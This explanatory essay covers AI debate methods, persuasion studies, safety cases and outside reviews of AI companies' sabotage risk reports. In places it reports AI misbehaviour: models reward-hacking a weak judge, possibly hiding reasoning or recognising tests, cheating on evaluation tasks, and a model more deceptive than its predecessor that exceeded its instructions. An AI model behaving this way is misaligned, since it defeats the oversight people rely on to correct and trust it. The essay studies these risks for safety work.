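*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a less formal example in which one system, the author, writes a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value. The author defends the function by tracing through it, and the critic objects to a single step, a library call. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version without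 understanding the rest of the program.

### When nobody can find the mistake

Bob wins the debate about the calculation only if he can locate Alice's mistake. In 2020, after experiments with human debaters, Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments. Every step in these arguments was plausible, and the honest debater was sure that the conclusion was false but could not say which step was wrong.

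One example is a number x that is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. Suppose Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but he can only guess which. If he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten, and he has to guess again. To find a factor with 300 digits, he would need about 300 lucky guesses in a row.

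If the judge sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there was a mistake somewhere, Bob could defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

In 2023 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered with doubly-efficient debate, in which an honest debater can win with modest computation even against an opponent with far more. The debaters must write out the entire argument in steps that a person could judge, although the judge looks at only a few of them. The method assumes that a complete argument exists and is short enough to write. For the large program, the author would have to document how and why every piece of code works, which would lose much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

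In prover-estimator debate, the method in the 2025 paper, Alice still repeatedly divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob gives a probability for each instead of having to find the mistake. After each division, Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. She earns points in proportion to his error, but only if she names the right direction. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's probability as the standard.

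In the prime number example, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range that doesn't contain it, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the factor among ten smaller ranges in the next round, he will be off by at most about one point. So Alice gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself.

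A drawback of the method is that Bob can also attack a correct argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if she knows the answer to every part and the conclusion is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't greatly change the probability of the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of the studies did, then up to a sixth of all the studies could be worthless without changing the majority. A long chain of reasoning in which every step must hold is much less stable. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the method rejects them even if they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

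Bob's work also grows quickly with q, the number of parts in each round. The formula for it includes a factor of 2^(3q), so going from three parts to ten multiplies this factor by about two million. The theory assumes that training finds the winning strategies and that people judge the last small questions correctly.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was also wrong because of how that version defined stability. Three of the present authors found and corrected the mistake. The corrected theorem rules out fewer arguments than doubly-efficient debate in some respects, but nobody has yet shown that important disputes usually have stable arguments on the correct side.

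### Experiments with human and model judges

In the first experiment, in 2018, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

Later researchers used questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate, and compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and found that judges did much better with debate than with no help. But the debaters could quote passages, and software could confirm that the quotations were genuine. These experiments therefore showed that debate can bring out hidden evidence. In later experiments where the judge could see all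 the evidence, the gains were smaller or absent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar technologies, and neither had a private source. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Debate made judges more accurate, while a single adviser left their accuracy about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

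| Judges | Comparison | Accuracy in the comparison | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2023) | One adviser | 74% | 84% |
| People (2024) | No help | 60% | 88% |
| Language models (2024) | No help | 48% | 76% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | Before the debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, Carro and colleagues | Before the debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | Before the debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
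| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | Before the debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gain for people is encouraging, but 57.6% accuracy is not dependable when guessing would have been right half the time. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, so it helps to ask how sure they are. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. When three identical copies of a model discussed their verdicts, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models did better.

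In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. In their setup, one model solves a coding or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. Debate beat one-sided advocacy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated objections as testimony instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding is useful because developers can measure both conditions before relying on a judge. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

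Things that have nothing to do with who is right also sway people's verdicts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgment, by adding length, jargon or logical fallacies, or by changing what came first. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

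Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so the average rhetorical trick may have a smaller effect than they measured. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways judges, so a trained debater could have a larger effect.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

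The difference in peak accuracy is small, but avoiding the later decline may matter more, because on tasks without known answers developers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop. But the result depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, even when the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers add such limits.

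### Is judging research easier than producing it?

These methods would be less necessary if people could recognise good work without them. Christiano argued in 2022 that judging research is much easier than producing it in almost every field. For example, a physicist can follow a derivation in an afternoon even if it took its author years to find. If Christiano is right, people could have AI systems do AI safety research and keep the sound results.

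John Wentworth disagreed that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. One of his examples was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the room and so draws warm outside air in through gaps. Buyers feel the cold air coming from the machine and give it good reviews because they don't know what else to check. A more extreme example comes from computer science, where anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will stop.

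Much of this disagreement depends on what the reviewer has to establish. A reviewer can confirm a proposed factor of a large number with a single division. Showing that a design has no dangerous flaw is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every possible flaw, including those nobody has thought of. Most claims about safety are of this second kind, so factoring is a poor guide to how hard they are to judge.

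In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith distinguished three kinds of research: work that aims to raise a measurable score, ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work that neither experiments nor proofs can settle. He thought conceptual work would be the hardest to evaluate. He hoped that AI systems could safely do much of the experimental work first, and that the results would help people evaluate the rest. Reviewers could also examine how a system reached its conclusions, though this works only if its stated reasoning accurately reflects the reasoning it used.

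OpenAI's mathematical work is evidence both for and against the idea that a weaker reviewer can check a stronger reasoner's argument. When a result has a Lean proof, a computer can check the steps quickly, and experts only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim. Without one, specialists may need months to review a result that took the model a few hours of computing. If mathematicians can't keep up with arguments in a field with agreed standards of proof, reviewers of conceptual research are unlikely to do better.

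Reviewers' mistakes do more harm when developers train the system on the reviewers' verdicts. If reviewers consistently prefer reassuring arguments, for example, the system will learn to produce them, whether or not they are sound.

### AI systems that out-persuade experts

AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports a series of experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with either an AI system or one of 56 elite competitive debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems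 moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

The advantage seems to come mostly from how much information the AI systems supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

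These were mostly political questions without agreed answers, so the experiments don't show that AI can argue for a falsehood as effectively as for the truth. Unlike the judge of a debate, the participants also had no opposing speaker and no particular duty to check anything. But a reviewer can't check hundreds of words of new claims as fast as an AI system can write them. Limiting the length of arguments is one precaution, and it helped in Kenton and colleagues' training experiments. They warn, however, that a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a real but complicated mistake.

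## How do outside reviewers judge arguments that no machine can check?

A proof checker can't judge an argument that a telescope will unfold in space, or that a company can safely release a language model, because these arguments rely on test results, expert judgment and predictions about conditions nobody has met yet. Engineers in many industries write such arguments as safety cases so that people who didn't build the system can look for weak points. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, British regulators began to require safety cases from offshore operators.

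*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true or false statement about the system. Evidence consists of facts, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Authors usually also state their assumptions, which are premises they don't try to support, and list defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any other part of the case.

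### A safety case in five lines

Suppose a hospital wants a neural network to examine chest X-rays as they arrive and move any that show a collapsed lung to the front of the radiologists' queue. The developer submits this safety case:

1. **Claim:** With the network in use, radiologists will read the X-rays of at least 98% of patients with a collapsed lung within 30 minutes.
2. **Argument:** The network flags 99% of collapsed lungs, and radiologists read flagged X-rays first.
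3. **Evidence:** In a test on last year's X-rays, the network flagged 594 of 600 collapsed lungs.
4. **Assumption:** Next year's X-rays will resemble last year's.
5. **Defeater and reply:** Many of the 600 patients already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, so the network may have learned to recognise drains. However, maps of the pixels that most affected its answers show that it looks at the lung.

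A reviewer can object to every line of the argument. The claim leaves out patients with other emergencies, who may wait longer because flagged X-rays go first, so the claim could be true even if the network did more harm than good.

The argument is missing a step, because reading flagged X-rays first doesn't guarantee reading them within 30 minutes. If the hospital takes 300 X-rays a day, three of them show a collapsed lung, and the network wrongly flags 10% of the others, radiologists will get about 30 false alarms a day. A radiologist working alone at night might take an hour to reach a real case.

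To check the evidence, the reviewer asks who decided which of last year's X-rays showed a collapsed lung. If the developer relied on the radiologists' original reports, any collapsed lung they missed counts as healthy, and the test can't show whether the network would have found it. The hospital may already know that the assumption is false, for instance if it plans to replace its scanners in March.

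The reply to the defeater is weak too. A drain lies across the lung, so the maps would highlight the lung whether the network had learned to recognise the drain or the collapsed lung. The reviewer asks the developer to count patients without drains separately. Suppose the network flagged 594 of the 600 patients, including all 500 who had drains. It then flagged only 94 of the 100 without drains, who most need it because doctors have already treated the others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a real classifier did worse on patients without drains.

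The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the evidence doesn't support it. The count of 94 in 100 is a rebutting defeater because it is evidence against the claim itself. The point about the pixel maps is only an undercutting defeater, because the network might still recognise collapsed lungs well. Reviewers who can't run their own tests will mostly find undercutting defeaters, so they often conclude that a claim lacks support without knowing whether it is true.

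For AI agents, which take many actions in pursuit of a goal, the argument may be the weakest part of the case. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. For example, an agent that remembers earlier sessions changes somewhat in the week after its test, even if nobody updates it. Its developers may have run every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in use. Richard and colleagues think that narrower claims are still possible, such as those about a limited set of missions, and that test results should have an expiry date.

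### The James Webb telescope

NASA had to judge an argument of this kind before launching the James Webb Space Telescope, which cost nearly $10 billion. The telescope needed a sunshield the size of a tennis court, with five layers of thin coated plastic. The shield had to fold up inside a rocket and stretch out in space. If it tore or opened only partly, the telescope would probably be too warm to detect the faint infrared light it was built for.

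*How NASA decided Webb was ready* (Leitner and Hyde, 2022) explains why neither a track record nor a realistic test was available. Nobody had operated a space telescope of similar design. The observatory was too big to unfold completely in a vacuum chamber, so engineers tested the telescope and the sunshield separately. They used pulleys and cables to offset gravity on parts of the structure, but couldn't do this for all of it. They opened the sunshield several times on the ground, and no test went entirely to plan. Some people thought NASA should repeat the test until it succeeded several times in a row.

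In December 2020 the director of NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center asked Leitner and Hyde, who worked at Goddard but not on the telescope, to assess the risks as a whole. They spent about three months on the assessment, starting with the project's register of risks. Many older entries had only the form "if this event occurs, this consequence will follow," which gives no indication of how likely the event is. Entries in Goddard's newer format start with an existing condition, followed by what might happen because of it and what the result would be, so a reviewer has something to check.

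They also examined the faults that had appeared since late 2019, including tears in the sunshield, trouble with cable tension, and small errors in size that could add up across the observatory. The project had found and corrected the cause of each. But many of the repairs came after the last test of the full observatory, so Leitner and Hyde checked them against its final configuration and looked for ways one repair might affect another.

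Leitner and Hyde combined the most important risks into two and rated each one's likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5. A likelihood of 1 means a probability between 0.1% and 2%.

| What might happen in space | Result | Likelihood | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interaction that engineers had missed affects performance | The telescope works moderately less well | 2 | 3 |
| An interaction that engineers had missed or modelled badly stops a critical part from deploying | The mission fails | 1 | 5 |

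The reviewers advised against another sunshield test. They looked at all the faults together and concluded that some occurred because the flexible structure sagged out of its specified shape in gravity, while others came from wear and from the strain that repeated deployments put on staff. The sunshield material broke down with repeated folding and handling, so another test would almost certainly have increased the risk. Even a successful test would have given limited reassurance, because gravity on the ground can hold taut a cable that would go slack in space.

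NASA shipped the telescope without another test and launched it on 25 December 2021. All five layers of the sunshield opened in January, and the telescope began its scientific work that July.

The mission's success is only weak evidence that the ratings were right. A 1% estimate of the chance of failure implies a 99% chance of success, and a 30% estimate implies a 70% chance, so success favours the first estimate by only about 1.4 to 1. The case against another test is stronger than the ratings because it would hold for a wide range of probabilities. However, the project had already planned to skip the test. Leitner and Hyde gave it a better reason to do so and settled outsiders' doubts.

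### The Nimrod

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had a safety case too. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed or leaked and touched a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had finished the safety case the year before.

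Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft had assumed its conclusion. The people involved believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ, which was supposed to provide independent advice, endorsed the safety case without reading BAE's reports.

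The 30 years of flying were evidence, but nobody examined what they were evidence for. Engineers had hurriedly added the refuelling equipment in 1982, during the Falklands War, so part of the record came from aircraft without it. The safety case could have found dangers that had not yet caused an accident, but its authors treated the lack of accidents as proof that there were no dangers. Leitner and Hyde, by contrast, started from the faults and recorded two serious risks that NASA would have to accept at launch. Haddon-Cave recommended short documents that people could understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to remind their authors to look for risks.

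### Research on reviewers and confidence scores

It's hard to say how often reviewers miss flaws like these. In 2006 William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues studied several real safety cases, including one for halving the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace. They found recurring kinds of bad reasoning, such as omitting important evidence or assuming that a system is safe because each of its parts is, and compiled a list of fallacies for authors and reviewers to watch for. They showed that professional safety cases can contain elementary mistakes, but they couldn't tell what share of the mistakes reviewers catch, because nobody knew how many there were. To measure that, researchers would have to plant known flaws in a safety case and count how many the reviewers found.

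Numerical scores may not make reviews more objective. Many researchers have proposed ways to assign a degree of confidence to each piece of evidence and calculate how much confidence the top claim deserves. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 such methods and found that every one could give implausible results when they altered the examples its proponents had used. They also found that proponents rarely tested their methods with experiments or historical cases, and usually just presented an example where the answer looked reasonable.

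Combining a reviewer's confidence figures into one number can mislead. Suppose an aircraft's safety case covers ten hazards, and a reviewer is 99% confident that the designers have dealt with nine of them but only 10% confident about the tenth, an engine fire. The average is about 90%, which sounds fairly safe even though the reviewer thinks the fire hazard probably hasn't been dealt with. Multiplying the ten figures gives about 9%, which is more sensible here, but multiplication assumes that the doubts are independent and leaves out any hazard that nobody listed.

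Stephen Barrett and colleagues had a similar experience in 2025 when they tried to put numbers on a safety case about whether an AI model could help with cyberattacks. They struggled to get meaningful figures, but trying showed them where they could improve the argument. Numbers seem to help reviewers start discussing a disagreement more than they help resolve it.

### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

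AI companies have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not entirely negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, which had examined the case for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

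The case relied on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long, complicated tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted from one conversation to the next. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data, and Anthropic's staff answered their questions in writing and in calls.

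METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not punished the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. Such punishment could teach the model to hide them. Anthropic first replied that the pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. METR ran no test of its own on this point, but its request for details led Anthropic to investigate further, find evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revise parts of its report.

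METR's main remaining objection was to the second claim. Opus 4 might have learned to conceal bad motives or recognise tests without having to reason about it in writing. If so, the evidence that it couldn't hide complicated reasoning would not help. During the review, the number of significant issues fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, although some of the final issues were new. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited. But it had to take a good deal on trust, because it managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers and couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into the models.

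Anthropic's next report of this kind covered Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Five of them first gave positive answers about whether better tools could make the model a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after someone followed up with them, so in the final results none of the 16 believed it. METR couldn't tell how much the follow-up had pressured the five.

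The reviewers also doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's intentions were sensitive enough, because Opus 4.6 might recognise artificial scenarios. They knew of bad behaviour that those tests had missed, such as cheating on METR's own tasks. Anthropic privately told METR that one set of experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill at completing suspicious tasks unnoticed. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect hidden problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

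Anthropic revised the report, and METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the tests. It still agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

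In a third review, published in May, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted its conclusion that Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. On this evidence alone, METR said, it would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

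METR's position is consistent, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But in both 2026 reviews it filled gaps in the argument with a record of public use, which did not exist when the decision to release the model was made. That record also becomes less useful as models improve, because a model able to sabotage research might cause no incidents in its first few weeks while it waits for a better opportunity.

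### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

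卜 describes the proposed procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The people responsible for a training run explain how they will train the model to behave well, confine it and monitor it. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument, writes a dissent and separately estimates the risk, and the people responsible have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the documents, and any one of them can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause the affected runs immediately if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. Auditors would get enough access to check whether the safety case is valid.

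The written dissent makes one person responsible for looking for defeaters, and the veto lets any one unconvinced leader stop a run. The Nimrod's safety case had no working equivalent. But the dissenter and the leaders all work for OpenAI and may share its assumptions and its interest in finishing the run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts whether the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

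### Access and independence

A company controls what an outside reviewer can see and publish, which limits the flaws they can find and warn the public about. When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had the right to veto publication but didn't use it, though METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, had better terms because the companies had no right to approve it. METR warned that even this pilot was not designed to hold the companies robustly to account.

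In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports the terms Anthropic agreed with METR in October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms of the agreements OpenAI signed with four organisations in November. The arrangements differ considerably.

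| Reviewer | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data or details of model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public, but can't veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic must approve |
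| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and safety case documents | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Apollo will examine four claims that could appear in a safety case: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

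METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey it had proposed. thezvi welcomes all four agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, they can talk only to certain staff, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The last gap seems the most serious, because a reviewer who confirms that a safety case is sound on paper learns little if the company doesn't do what it describes.

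OpenAI says the assessors will have "deep access" and that their work will help uncover failures it hasn't anticipated. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company also presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments. But the accord is voluntary, and Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own reviewers, so they can also decline to invite them back. NDTV notes that experts see letting companies choose their reviewers as a threat to the reviewers' independence.

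Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had all co-written the 2025 case for monitoring chains of thought. The company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage other staff from speaking openly about risks. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way a cautious employee might now tell a reviewer less.

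### Informing a decision or justifying it

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show their system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She proposed that engineers try to show the system is unsafe instead. On this view, the Nimrod safety case was an extreme example of a bias that safety cases usually encourage, and more detail might only have made people more confident in a mistake.

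David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, thinks the main problem is a culture in which the company rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. If he is right, requiring another document before each launch won't help much. OpenAI says it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

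Supporters of safety cases can point to decisions by OpenAI that went against its commercial interests. In August 2026, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and had exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company now uses safety cases and demands stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, and that these requirements slow its releases.

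These decisions show that evidence can stop a company, which the Nimrod's safety case never did. They are less clearly a success for safety cases, because the reported reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra were poor test results, which could have led to the same decision without a structured argument. The August delay also followed the attack on Hugging Face.

Reviewers can judge whether an argument could have changed a decision by checking whether its authors said beforehand what would change their minds. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know when the conclusion ought to change. In 2026, METR complained that Anthropic still had not said, even roughly, how much bad behaviour, or what kind, would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without such a limit, the authors can dismiss each new incident as too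 minor to matter.

METR finished both of its sabotage reviews after Anthropic had released the models, so the reviews could influence only later releases. For example, after METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on its models' reasoning, the company suggested steps in that direction for future models.
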